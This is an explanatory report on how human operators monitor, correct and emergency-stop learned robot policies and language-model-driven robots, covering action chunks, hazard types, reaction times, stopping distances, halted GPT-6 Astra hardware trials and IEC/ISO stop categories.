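# Human operators intervening to stop risky actions of learned robot policies

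## What is a learned robot policy, and what can an operator do to stop it?

A learned policy is a robot controller trained from data rather than programmed with fixed movements. It converts camera images, readings of the robot's joints and often a written instruction into movements. Training data never cover everything a robot will meet, so a policy occasionally drives an arm into the table or closes a gripper on the wrong object. A human operator therefore often watches the robot, either from beside it or on a screen far away, and can stop it, correct it or steer it directly. An intervention is any act by which the operator changes what the policy would have done. A cancellation is an intervention that keeps a proposed action from starting or ends it before completion. The operator is often protecting equipment, including the arm, its gripper and whatever lies within reach, but stopping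 the robot can also prevent an injury to someone's hand.

### One control cycle

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy controlling a single Franka arm. Each cycle starts with an observation, which consists of the current camera images, the measured state of the arm and the task instruction. From these the policy computes an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that it issues all at once. Here a chunk holds 30 actions, and each action gives a position and orientation for the gripper and a command to open or close it. The arm carries out 20 actions per second, so a full chunk would last a second and a half. But after ten actions, or half a second, the system queries the policy again with new images, and the arm switches to the new chunk and drops the rest of the old one.

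A low-level controller sits between the policy and the motors. The policy generates chunks of actions and the controller executes them, as *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes. The controller works out how the joints must turn to bring the gripper to the requested pose, then drives the motors. It treats a pose on the far side of a glass rack like any other, unless an engineer has programmed a limit that rules it out.

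Computing a chunk takes time, and robots handle this delay in two ways. In synchronous execution, the robot finishes its actions, then holds its position and last gripper command until the next chunk is ready (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *VLALagBench*). In asynchronous execution, it keeps moving on the old chunk while the policy computes the new one. Either way, the arm acts on old images. If the robot executes H actions per chunk and the computation lasts L steps, the average action in synchronous execution uses an image (H − 1)/2 + L steps old. With five 50-millisecond actions per chunk and a 100-millisecond delay, that is 200 milliseconds. In the paper's simulations, a 100-millisecond delay cut success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5% when the target moved at 10 centimetres per second. For an operator, this means that if a cup has slid since the last image, the robot's current movement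 does not account for it.

### Why the next movement is hard to predict

A conventionally programmed robot on a production line repeats a fixed path, so someone who has watched it for a morning knows where the arm will be in two seconds. A robot running a learned policy is much harder to predict after the same amount of watching, partly because of how these models produce movements.

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which build on a model pretrained on images and text. Wen and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a vision-language model encodes the camera images and the instruction, and a second component, the action expert, produces the next chunk of actions. Often the action expert starts from random noise and refines it over several passes into a smooth sequence of movements. Because of that random start, the same observation can lead to different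 motions, as Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeLoop*. An arm that avoided a bottle on one attempt may therefore hit it on the next, even if nothing on the table has changed.

A policy can also reach a situation that its training data barely contain, where its output may be poor in ways nobody has seen before. Lou and colleagues note that slight mistakes in position or control can persist from one chunk to the next and compound over a long task, so a slightly crooked grasp in the first minute may lead to a collision in the fourth.

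A different arrangement uses a language model as the policy. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a setup in which no learned policy sits between the language model and the robot, and the model's weights stay fixed, with no training for the robot or the task. A model fine-tuned to map robot observations to actions counts as a VLA instead. In the paper's system, the model receives three camera images, the state of both arms and the number of steps left. It must respond with a command that either sets a target for one or both grippers or gives up the attempt. Ordinary software checks the target, plans a path for the joints and executes it at 25 steps per second. The next observation includes how far from the target the gripper ended up.

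In simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.48% success on a benchmark of 42 tasks, ahead of all 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% through the same interface. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on physical arms. The models could perform a variety of manipulations but lacked the precision and efficiency to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions.

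A language model can give an operator a stated reason for its actions, which a VLA doesn't normally do. In Zhang and colleagues' system, every motion command comes with a note, such as "I will lift a few millimetres first to confirm they are secure." These notes are useful but can be wrong. In one run, the experimenters had reversed the coordinate axes without explaining the change, though the altered limits for the model's targets gave it a clue. In its fourth note, the model said it would move towards a pair of scissors, and an operator who judged the command by that note would have allowed it. In its fifth, the model acknowledged that it had had forward and back the wrong way round.

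### Approving and watching

An operator may have to approve each action before the robot takes it, or may only watch the robot act. If the operator does nothing, the robot stays still under the first arrangement but moves under the second.

Approval suits a slow policy. The language-model loop above already stops after every command while software checks the target, and a person could approve the command at the same point. Those experiments allowed 100 model calls per attempt, so approving every command for one stacking job could take up to 100 decisions, which is tedious but feasible. A person could not keep up with the Franka setup, where two new chunks a second would require 120 decisions a minute.

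So the operator of a VLA usually watches and breaks in. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes a supervisor who follows the execution and takes the controls when the policy is about to act wrongly. The survey's term for this is human-gated intervention. Since constant watching is expensive, robot-gated methods leave it to software to decide when to call the person. (Research on human-machine cooperation sorts such arrangements into finer levels of automation.)

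Operators also vary in how much they can see before they intervene. Jiang and colleagues call a correction reactive when the operator judges only by what the robot is visibly doing, and proactive when the operator can preview the motion to come. Their operators wear a headset that draws the planned path of the two gripper tips in the real workspace as coloured trails, darker towards the end. This is still watching rather than approval, because the arm follows the trail unless the operator squeezes a trigger. The preview shows all 30 planned actions, but the arm normally executes only ten before a new chunk replaces the rest, so an alarming final stretch may never happen.

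### From refusal to ending the session

The available interventions differ in how much control they take from the policy.

Refusing a proposed action is the mildest intervention, since the robot hasn't moved yet and the policy must produce another action. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, software rejects targets that are out of bounds or out of reach and returns an error message, and the model tries again from the same observation. The software doesn't guarantee a path free of collisions, however. In one simulated run, Astra knocked over the tower it was building while reaching for the next block. A person could refuse a target that is reachable but unwise, but would have to know the route as well as the destination.

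A pause interrupts a motion already under way. Typically the arm holds its position and the gripper keeps its last command, as in the waiting periods of synchronous execution. A vague suspicion is reason enough to pause if the operator knows that holding still is harmless, as when the arm is holding a bottle in mid-air. An arm that is pressing on something may keep pressing during the pause. Pausing also doesn't fix the problem that prompted it. Lou and colleagues tested a related remedy in simulation, drawing a new action from the robot's current position whenever their software predicted trouble. Collisions, jams or uncontrolled motion still occurred in 16.6% of runs, compared with 5.2% when the arm first backed up to an earlier safe position. Their explanation is that a new action may not free a wedged arm.

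In a correction, the policy keeps running while the operator adds to its output. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), which deals with robot hands, calls this copilot shared control. The policy remains primary, the person makes small local adjustments, and numerical weights set how much each contributes. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a similar interface, CR-DAgger, for tasks with a lot of contact, where the operator feeds in a continuous stream of small offsets without interrupting the policy. The operator must be confident that the policy is roughly right and know in which direction it is off, because a small nudge can fix an insertion that is two millimetres out but not an arm that is reaching for the wrong object.

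The operator can also take over and move the robot directly. In the Franka setup, the operator does this by holding down a trigger on a hand controller. The system first aligns the controller with the gripper's current pose so that the arm doesn't jump, and the gripper then follows the operator's hand. Other laboratories use pairs of arms. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), software triggers the handover, and each working arm then copies a second arm that the operator moves. Takeover requires more knowledge than any other intervention, because the operator has to be able to perform the movement and judge when the policy is fit to continue. To help with that judgment, Jiang and colleagues keep the policy running in the background and display what it would do. When the operator lets go of the trigger, the policy regains control at once, without waiting for the next query.

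The emergency stop needs hardly any of this. It is a dedicated safety function, usually a red button, that halts the machine whatever the policy commands, and the operator need only believe that continuing is worse than stopping. How quickly the arm comes to rest depends on the type of stop, and the robot then stays halted until someone resets it. Some stop commands are not emergency stops in this sense. *VoiceGuard* (2026), a system for robot arms on wheelchairs, lets the user halt the arm by voice at any moment, through a software layer outside the AI model and above the arm's built-in protections. Those protections respond to contact or exceeded limits, neither of which indicates that the user wants the arm to stop.

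Ending the session abandons the attempt. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), a method for improving policies with human help, the operator triggers an "emergency reset" when the robot is in a dangerous state or a deadlock that no intervention can correct, and the system records a failure. People can also end a whole series of trials, as Zhang and colleagues did. The operator needs a record of what has gone wrong so far to make that decision, since a single bad movement would seldom justify it.

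### Hazard or task failure?

Many of a policy's mistakes are harmless. Lou and colleagues use the word "hazard" only for an event that risks damage or loss of control, not for an ordinary task failure such as a missed grasp. They count collisions, stuck arms and uncontrolled motion as hazards to the robot's body, and dropping, toppling or wrongly disturbing things as hazards to objects. Knocking a beaker off the bench is a hazard even if the robot then completes the task.

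Some cases are harder to judge. Suppose a gripper is lowering a tube into a rack, misses the hole and presses the tube against the rim. The next movement may correct the mistake, or the tube may be about to break. At that moment the two cases look the same, because in both the gripper has stopped short of its target. The cameras may not help. Even a clear picture doesn't show how hard the arm is pushing, and the view may be blocked. In a simulated tube task, the held tube blocked one wrist camera's view, and Astra had to move the other arm to see the rack. *HiL-ResRL* reports a similar problem with a plug and socket, where the camera at the robot's base may not show that the plug is only partly in, though a person can tell.

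By Lou and colleagues' definitions, the tube becomes a hazard once the arm is stuck, before any glass cracks. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), takes a similar view, listing jamming and excessive force among the contact risks that can damage objects or make a task unrecoverable. The drawback of this view is that many harmless jams will count as hazards.

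The best clue is probably the arm's next movement. If it is about to lift and shift sideways, the operator can leave it alone, but if it is about to go further down, the tube is in danger. A preview lets the operator see which movement is coming. Without one, the operator has to guess or wait while the tube stays under load. Pausing may not relieve the pressure, since an arm that holds its position can keep pushing. Raising the gripper by a few millimetres would relieve it, and little is lost if the insertion was merely clumsy.

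## Which policy actions damage equipment?

When a robot arm jams a tube in a rack, it can damage both the glass and itself. Lou and colleagues call the hazard to the arm body-level and the hazard to the glass object-level. One event can be both, as when the robot's forearm knocks over a bottle. The distinction matters most when an operator reacts late, because backing up will often free a wedged arm but won't repair a broken beaker.

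Both classes are common when policies run unsupervised. Lou and colleagues ran π0, a VLA, 384 times across 24 simulated manipulation tasks. Body-level hazards occurred in 20.8% of runs and object-level hazards in 30.2%. The later π0.5 had body-level hazards in only 8.3% of runs. These figures overstate actual damage, because the simulator's rules flag contacts, topples and stalled arms even when a real robot would have been scratched at most.

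### Damage to the robot

When an arm swings into a table or a fixture, its kinetic energy goes into the gripper, the gears and whatever it hit. That energy grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it. A camera can show the gap between gripper and table shrinking before the collision, but it shows much less of the impact itself. A hard contact may peak and fade within a few milliseconds, while a camera running at 30 frames per second takes an image every 33 milliseconds. To find out how hard the arm struck, the operator needs a force sensor or a record of the motor current.

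Sensor placement also matters. A force sensor in the wrist measures loads on the gripper but misses a blow to the elbow, which can be detected only at the motors between the elbow and the base. A wrist camera usually faces away from the elbow, so it misses the blow too.

Two arms on one table can strike each other. An overhead camera shows them crossing but not whether one passes safely above the other, and the nearer arm may hide the farther one. Software can do better by calculating the distance between the arms from their joint angles and dimensions. This requires no camera or force sensor, but an engineer must have written the check.

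Simple limits on where each gripper may go do not prevent collisions between grippers if their ranges overlap. In the simulated setup that Zhang and colleagues used for GPT-6 Astra, the left gripper's range ran from −1.1 to 0.5 metres along one axis and the right gripper's from −0.5 to 1.1, with identical limits on the other two axes. Both grippers could therefore enter the same metre-wide strip. They need this overlap to pass objects across, but the limits alone would let the model send both to the same point.

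Pressing after contact is harder to see than a collision. Suppose a policy sends the gripper to a point 20 millimetres below the tabletop. The gripper stops at the surface, but the low-level controller still registers an error of 20 millimetres and pushes to close it. If the controller behaves like a spring, the force is

F = k × e

where e is the remaining error and k is the stiffness. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the arm presses with 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. A target 100 millimetres below the surface would give 100 newtons. Some controllers also accumulate the error over time, so the push grows until a motor reaches its limit. On camera, the gripper is resting on the table in all of these cases. The gap between commanded and measured position is a clue, but an operator would need to know the stiffness to turn it into a force.

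A stalled arm can also overload its motors. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so pushing twice as hard produces about four times the heat. An arm straining at its limit looks much like an arm at rest, so an operator needs current or temperature readings to tell them apart. Current readings may still miss a light touch that bends a thin part, because friction in the gears masks small forces.

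### Damage to objects

A gripper can crush an object by squeezing too hard. An operator watching a camera can see a paper cup buckle in time to open the gripper, but a glass vial looks the same until it cracks. The policy's command may not specify a force. In Zhang and colleagues' interface, the gripper command is a number from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), and the gripper's own controller determines how hard it squeezes. In one simulated run, Astra noted that the gripper had closed against a pair of scissors instead of shutting fully. This showed that something was between the fingers, but not how hard they were gripping it. Measuring the force requires fingertip sensors or a reading of the gripper motor's current.

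A drop often starts with a weak grip. Once the camera shows the object falling, it is too late for the operator to act, although a close view from the wrist may show the object slipping between the fingers beforehand. A force sensor in the wrist is also too late, because it registers the loss of weight when the object leaves the gripper. Fingertip sensors that detect slipping are most likely to give a warning in time.

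Cameras are better than force or joint sensors for detecting when the arm is about to hit, or has hit, an object other than its target. Tipping over an empty bottle barely changes the force readings, and joint readings don't help before contact. When Lou and colleagues removed images from their hazard-predicting software, object-level hazards occurred in 21.9% of runs, compared with 6.8% with images. Limiting the software to a single moment raised the rate to 19.8%, because a snapshot doesn't show how fast the arm is approaching.

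Jamming during insertion can damage the part, the socket and the arm. The camera image shows that the part has stopped short, but it may not show why. The part may be resting flat on the rim, in which case a small sideways shift would let it in, or it may be wedged at an angle, in which case pushing harder only tightens it. A wrist sensor that measures force in several directions can often distinguish the two cases, because a wedged part also pushes sideways.

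Astra had no force readings in simulation and completed none of its 50 tube-insertion attempts, while the best trained policy succeeded in 59.3%. Force readings might not have been enough for Astra to succeed. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), several older language models received the gripper's force readings after every movement of a simulated arm, but the best of them finished only 5.5% of a different set of tasks.

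Some damage comes from well-executed movements. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated scenes that require the same motion but differ in its consequences. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a cooktop. In another, it inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. The researchers trained four VLAs on safe demonstrations only. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they generally completed more of the dangerous ones too, and the same pattern appeared on a physical Franka arm.

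A force sensor would give much the same reading whether the robot set the power bank on the tray or on the cooktop. The camera image shows the danger, but only to someone who knows that a cooktop can set a battery on fire. An operator who watches for jerky or hesitant motion may miss the danger, because the arm will look competent. Chen and colleagues also record separately when a robot reaches a nearly irreversible stage, such as having the power bank in place over the cooktop. A robot that fumbles the release may fail the task by the simulator's criteria and still start a fire.

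### The halted GPT-6 Astra trials

In the best-documented recent case of a language model damaging real hardware, Zhang and colleagues stopped tests on the hardware version of their simulated benchmark and never completed the official protocol. They give few details, and the only reason they cite for stopping is the model's repeated "physically unreasonable or unsafe actions", some of which damaged hardware.

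Zhang and colleagues do not say what broke, who stopped the robot or what standard they applied when they ended the tests. They mention "incidents" in the plural, so there were at least two, but they don't give the number. Readers can't tell whether a gripper hit a table, an arm forced a plug into a socket or something else happened. The cause would matter to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. A lower speed limit, for example, would soften a collision but wouldn't stop an arm that keeps pressing.

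The paper does include operators' notes from separate tests on a Franka arm and a two-armed humanoid. According to the notes, Astra dropped a cup in mid-air, spilled some water by pouring from too high, failed to get toast into a slot, and sometimes described a correction too late to carry it out. But in those tests Astra commanded joint positions directly, through a different interface, so the notes can't explain the damage in the halted trials.

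### A reachable target with an unsafe path

The paper describes the software between Astra and the motors in detail for the simulated robot, and implies that the halted hardware trials used the same interface. The model names a target by setting any of 14 numbers. Each of the two arms has three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper opening. The software rejects targets that are out of bounds or out of reach and tries to plan a path to the rest. The bounds are simple ranges, such as 0.7 to 1.565 metres for the gripper's height. When the software executes an accepted path, it moves the arm and then changes the gripper opening.

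The checks on limits and reach establish only that the arm can be at the target position, so it could still hit something on the way. A path planner can only steer around obstacles that are in its map, and a bottle that someone has just put on the table usually isn't. The arm may also take an indirect path. When each joint turns smoothly from one angle to another, the gripper usually moves along a curve, and the elbow swings out along a different one.

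Once the software accepts a target, the model gets no new images until the movement is over, so it can't detect or stop a long reach that starts to go wrong halfway. Only the robot's built-in protections or a person can end the movement early. The model has a command to abandon an attempt it judges to be beyond recovery, but it can't issue that command until its next turn.

Limited perception makes a model more likely to choose bad targets. Astra had to estimate distances from ordinary colour images, without depth measurements or object positions. An error of a few centimetres in height can make a gripper push into a bowl instead of hovering over it. Zhang and colleagues saw errors in lift height, approach angle and timing even when the model appeared to have understood the task. They don't attribute these errors entirely to missing physical knowledge, because poor perception or a clumsy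 interface could also cause them.

### Why the 33 retained trials give no reliability estimate

Zhang and colleagues kept 33 trials from around the time of the halt. The trials cover 12 tasks and three arm models, with 21 trials on the Piper, nine on the ARX X5 and three on the Piper X. Only one trial, an attempt at stacking bowls, succeeded completely, a success rate of 3.03%. Four others earned partial credit. Three trained policies that had completed the official 18-task protocol scored between 7.20% and 24.40%.

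Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers directly. They call the 33 trials a selected sample but don't explain how they selected them. The four bowl-stacking trials in the sample are numbered 4, 5, 6 and 8, which suggests that the team ran others and didn't keep them. The sample makes Astra look safer than it was if the missing trials include those that broke equipment, but it may make Astra look worse if the team mostly kept trials from just before the halt, when things were going badly.

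The sample would be too small even without the selection. One success in 33 independent trials gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 16% for the true success rate. Each task has only one to four trials, and the arms differ from task to task, so a bad result on one arm may reflect the task. For example, all six attempts to insert tubes or a charger scored zero, but the three tube attempts used the ARX X5 and the three charger attempts used the Piper.

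A robot can damage equipment and still finish its task, so a success rate does not measure safety. The paper does not report how many damaging incidents occurred, or over how many trials or hours, so readers cannot estimate how often Astra damages equipment. The incidents do show that a model can rank first in simulation and still be too dangerous to keep running on real arms. Zhang and colleagues' impression is that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it executed them safely.

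### Other stops in tests of language models

Other teams have run Astra on real robots. Zhang and colleagues describe manipulation results from Robocurve and from Jia and colleagues (*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*) as strong, but note that the reports used selected tasks, small custom test suites and different interfaces. Strong results on selected tasks don't show how often an operator had to stop the robot. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) cites five technical reports on Astra as a manipulation policy, including Zhang and colleagues' own, and treats them as only a partial account of what the model can do.

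Berman and colleagues describe two stops on a physical robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2. They gave several language models control of it and asked them to find their way around an office. In the simulated version of these tests, the model sends speed and turning commands to a pretrained walking controller, which moves the legs. The language model is therefore only part of the policy, although it still decides where the robot goes.

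In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 was steering using a crosshair drawn on the camera image. The camera showed a small trash can clearly throughout, and the model recognised it but concluded that it was out of the way because it appeared to the left of the crosshair. The can was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. By Lou and colleagues' definitions, this was a hazard to both the robot's body and an object.

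The other stop happened during a task in which the model had to find an overturned table marked with a large blue X and walk the robot up to it. The robot started about 25 feet from the table, facing away from it. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and charged at the door. Someone stopped the robot before it could hit the door and damage the door or itself. Anyone in the room could see that the table was behind the robot, but the forward camera showed a table straight ahead.

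These two incidents don't give a rate either, because Berman and colleagues' account of the incidents doesn't include the number of runs or the total number of stops. Berman and colleagues say they could not run many real-world trials. In another run, Opus 4.6 turned the robot towards some plants and a water cooler instead of the open corridor, and they don't say whether anyone stepped in.

Anthropic's other robot-dog experiment had two rounds. In the second, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026, *Project Fetch*) ran three trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 connected to a robot dog's sensors and wrote programs to control it. A researcher approved the model's commands and its move to each new task. The report mentions no stops or refused commands, but it doesn't say how many commands the researcher reviewed, so the lack of reported refusals is weak evidence that every command was safe. Approving a command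 also differs from approving each movement, because one command can start a program that moves the robot many times.

According to Anthropic, in the first round of that experiment, in August 2025, a team of its employees using a program largely written by Claude told their robot dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. Another team's table stood less than five metres away, and the organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. The team had made an arithmetic mistake, and no learned policy was to blame. But the command had the same weakness as a long reach by Astra, because the robot would carry it out to the end whatever was in the way.

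Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers document any safety intervention when they interpret a controller's performance. How researchers count stopped runs can change a result considerably. If a robot succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and an operator stops 20 of the others, the success rate is 30% if the stopped attempts count as failures and 37.5% if the researchers leave them out. A reader who sees only the second figure won't know that an operator stopped any attempts.

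## How does an operator notice and cancel an action in time?

When an operator stops a run, whether the equipment stays intact depends mostly on how far the robot moves between the first sign of danger and standstill. In that time the operator has to see the movement, recognise the danger, decide to act and press a button. The signal then has to reach the robot, whose arm keeps moving at full speed until it starts to brake.

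### From the first sign to the button

An operator standing beside the robot sees the arm without delay, but only from one side. A remote operator may have several camera views, all slightly delayed. If the camera, network and screen together add 0.2 seconds, an arm moving at half a metre per second is 10 centimetres past the position shown on screen.

A preview of the planned path gives the earliest warning. But in Jiang and colleagues' headset, only the first half second of the displayed path is fixed. A surprised person takes about that long to react, so the operator often has to judge by the later part, which may still change. Force readings give the latest warning because they don't respond until the arm touches something. That is too late to prevent a collision but can be early enough to keep a jam from causing damage, because the load may last several seconds before anything breaks.

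*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) divides the operator's share of the delay into perception, decision and hand movement. Perception usually takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, but longer in difficult conditions, such as when the arm is hard to see. The operator then weighs the risk of stopping the robot needlessly against the risk of missing a danger. Under pressure to keep a production line moving, people may want stronger evidence before they press the stop button.

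For the hand movement, Helander and colleagues use Fitts' law, which relates the time to the distance and size of the target:

t = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. Reaching for a 5-centimetre button from 30 centimetres away therefore takes 0.19 to 0.32 seconds. In that time, a robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 to 16 centimetres. If the operator's hand is hovering over the button, this part of the delay almost disappears.

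An operator can doubt whether to press the stop button even with a hand already over it. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a 40-second video of a dancer moving close to a robot arm while an operator watches with her hand over a red button. At 12 seconds, she shifted her gaze to follow the end of the arm as it moved lower. At 29 seconds, it came near the dancer's thigh and she pressed the button, which cut the power and froze the robot. She said afterwards that she had been unsure whether she had pressed the button properly, and that she had worried about shutting the robot down while the dancer was enjoying the performance. Practising beforehand would help operators know whether they have pressed the button properly.

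### How far the arm travels

The distance from the first sign of danger to standstill is

d = v × t + b

where v is the arm's speed, t is the total delay before braking starts and b is the braking distance. If the arm slows uniformly, its average speed while braking is half its initial speed, so b is half of v times the braking time.

If an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second starts to brake after a 0.9-second delay and takes 0.1 seconds to stop, it travels 45 centimetres during the delay and 2.5 centimetres while braking, 47.5 centimetres in all. At 0.1 metres per second, the total is 9.5 centimetres. Nearly all of the distance comes from the delay, so perfect brakes would save the faster arm only 2.5 centimetres.

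In their simulated tests, Chen and colleagues count a task as started once the robot's gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. An operator who waited for that moment could stop the slow arm half a centimetre short of the object, but the fast arm would hit it.

The 0.9 seconds is only an assumption, but researchers have measured parts of the delay. Helander and colleagues asked nine men to hit a palm button whenever a robot arm overshot its usual target. Each trial had 20 to 30 movements, three of which overshot. Reaction time was about 0.40 seconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and 0.25 seconds at 45, probably because a fast overshoot is easier to see. As a result, the overrun rose only from 6 to 10.9 centimetres when the speed tripled. The reaction times are almost exactly the overrun divided by the speed, so they may already include some braking time.

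Surprise makes people slower. Helander and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but the arm moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop. Two standard deviations above that average is 1.42 seconds, a reasonable allowance for a slow response.

The signal adds comparatively little delay. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a timing budget for a Siemens work cell with a Unitree G1 humanoid. An emergency-stop signal takes 4 to 10 milliseconds at the input module, 15 to 40 in the safety controller, 30 to 39 on the wireless link and 5 to 20 in the robot's receiving software, for a total of 54 to 109 milliseconds. The system allows the wireless link up to 192 milliseconds before it declares the connection lost, so a signal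 could take as long as 262 milliseconds.

The table combines these reaction times with a signal delay of 109 milliseconds and the same assumed braking time of 0.1 seconds.

| Operator's reaction | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting an overshoot (0.25 s for the fast arm, 0.40 s for the slow one) | 20 cm | 6 cm |
| Surprised, average (0.53 s) | 34 cm | 7 cm |
| Surprised, slow (1.42 s) | 79 cm | 16 cm |

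These estimates combine data from different machines and people, and they are probably optimistic for learned policies because the fault in both experiments was obvious once it began. Someone watching a learned policy often has to work out whether an odd movement is a fault, and an operator whose attention has lapsed will take even longer.

### What an action chunk adds

An emergency stop acts on the motors, so the number of actions the policy has already issued doesn't matter. A cancel button in the policy's software may only prevent the next chunk of actions. In that case, the arm first finishes the current chunk, which adds the chunk's remaining duration to the delay.

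On Jiang and colleagues' Franka arm, a badly designed cancel button could add a delay of up to half a second, in which the arm would travel 25 centimetres at half a metre per second. If the arm played out each 1.5-second chunk of actions in full, the extra distance could reach 75 centimetres. The policy in *Hand-in-the-Loop* also predicts a sequence of actions, but the robot executes only the first before the policy predicts again, so almost no motion is left to play out after the operator cancels. By contrast, each of GPT-6 Astra's commands covers a whole reach, so blocking the next command would not stop the current one.

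A cancel button should discard the queued actions and tell the low-level controller to slow the arm and hold it in place. With such a button, long action chunks have one advantage for the operator. If the arm is committed to its next 1.5 seconds of motion, the interface can preview all of it accurately. But the arm also won't respond to anything that changes on the table during that time.

### Approval, veto and stopping in motion

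If the operator judges a movement before it starts, there is no stopping distance, but approving every action takes time. If a person needed two seconds to check each half-second chunk of movement, the robot would spend four-fifths of its time waiting, and the operator would make 24 decisions a minute. For a language model that issues up to 100 commands per attempt, two-second checks would add at most a little over three minutes, which is tolerable in an experiment. Checking first lets the operator prevent even a fast collision or an irreversible release, provided the plan shows it. A planned path for the gripper won't show a weak grip or an elbow swinging into a bottle.

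With a veto window, the software shows the operator the next movement, waits a fixed time, and then executes it unless the operator cancels it. The operator doesn't have to press anything for good movements but has to look at every one, because a movement goes ahead unchecked if they look away. The window must be long enough for a slow reaction. Half a second would be too short for many of the people in Sugimoto and colleagues' experiment. A window of 1.5 seconds would be long enough for most of them, but a robot with half-second chunks would take four times as long. The system could avoid the wait by showing the next chunk while the arm executes the current one, but the policy would then be planning from older images.

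Stopping the robot in motion adds no delay when the policy behaves well, because the operator presses a button only when something looks wrong. It works when damage would occur beyond the stopping distance or builds up slowly, such as when an arm drags a bin across the floor or a motor heats up against an obstacle. It can't undo a drop, and it will often be too late to prevent a collision when the motion starts 10 centimetres from the object.

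A sensible compromise is to watch most movements and require approval only for those that are hard to reverse. Chen and colleagues tested an automated version in simulation. A vision-language model checks the scene, and if it flags a problem, the software replaces the policy's action with a command to hold still. A query takes 1.2 to 3.0 seconds on average, depending on the model, so the software queries the model once at the start and then about every 20 steps in the background, and applies the latest answer. The check comes before the nearly irreversible stage because intervening later can be physically unstable. A person could do the same job, letting the arm carry a power bank across the kitchen but deciding whether to approve its descent onto a surface. Knowing when that stage begins is harder on a real robot, which usually lacks the exact object positions that the simulator uses to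 work it out.

### What the stop does to the machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, leaving friction or mechanical brakes to bring the machine to rest. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power on, so the motors can hold the machine in place.

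ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. The emergency stop must override every other function, and the machine must stay stopped until someone resets the device by hand. The reset itself must not set the machine moving again. The standard also treats the emergency stop as an addition to other protection, never a replacement for it. In Ding and colleagues' cell, the main protection is a light curtain, a set of beams across the open side that triggers a stop when something interrupts them. After any stop, the operator has to clear the opening or release the button and then confirm on a screen before work resumes. (Legal duties of human oversight are a separate matter.)

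Cutting the power can itself cause damage. An arm without brakes sags under its own weight, a suction gripper may lose its vacuum, and a gripper that needs power to squeeze may let go. An operator who cuts the power to keep the arm from hitting a table can therefore make it drop the beaker it is holding. Designers can reduce this risk by putting brakes on the joints and using grippers that stay closed without power.

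Some robots give the operator a choice of stops. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remotely operated robot with two Franka arms and two stop buttons. A wireless button makes the arms hold their position and cuts power to the wheeled base, so people can push the robot away. A button on the robot disconnects the battery and shuts down everything, including the sensors and the control computer, so it still works if the control software has failed. The wireless button is better when an arm is holding a full glass, though holding position under power resembles a category 2 stop, which ISO 13850 doesn't accept as an emergency stop.

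Holding the arm in place under power may also stop it sooner than cutting the power. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), a control loop that kept the arm at its last position stopped it in under 86 milliseconds on average after the system reported a person in the high-risk zone, compared with an estimated 400 milliseconds for cutting the power. An arm slowing uniformly from half a metre per second would travel about 2 centimetres in the shorter time and 10 in the longer. However, the measured time is an average over 20 crossings, so it doesn't give the worst case. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* plots both at different speeds, loads and arm extensions, and an installer should use figures like these for the actual robot and payload.

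A walking robot will fall if its motors lose power. Ding and colleagues therefore command their humanoid to stand still and balance, which they tentatively compare to a category 1 stop. If one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first, and halting too abruptly can topple it. The mechanical stop takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, longer than all the electronic delays combined. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds from the light curtain to standstill, but that total holds only for the measured wireless delay. With the full 192 milliseconds that the system allows, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

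The robot also reached a balanced standstill in all twelve tests that cut the communication link, three for each of four ways of cutting it. Twelve successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. The stop also relies on the robot's balancing software, which nobody has certified for safety.

### Limits that act before the person

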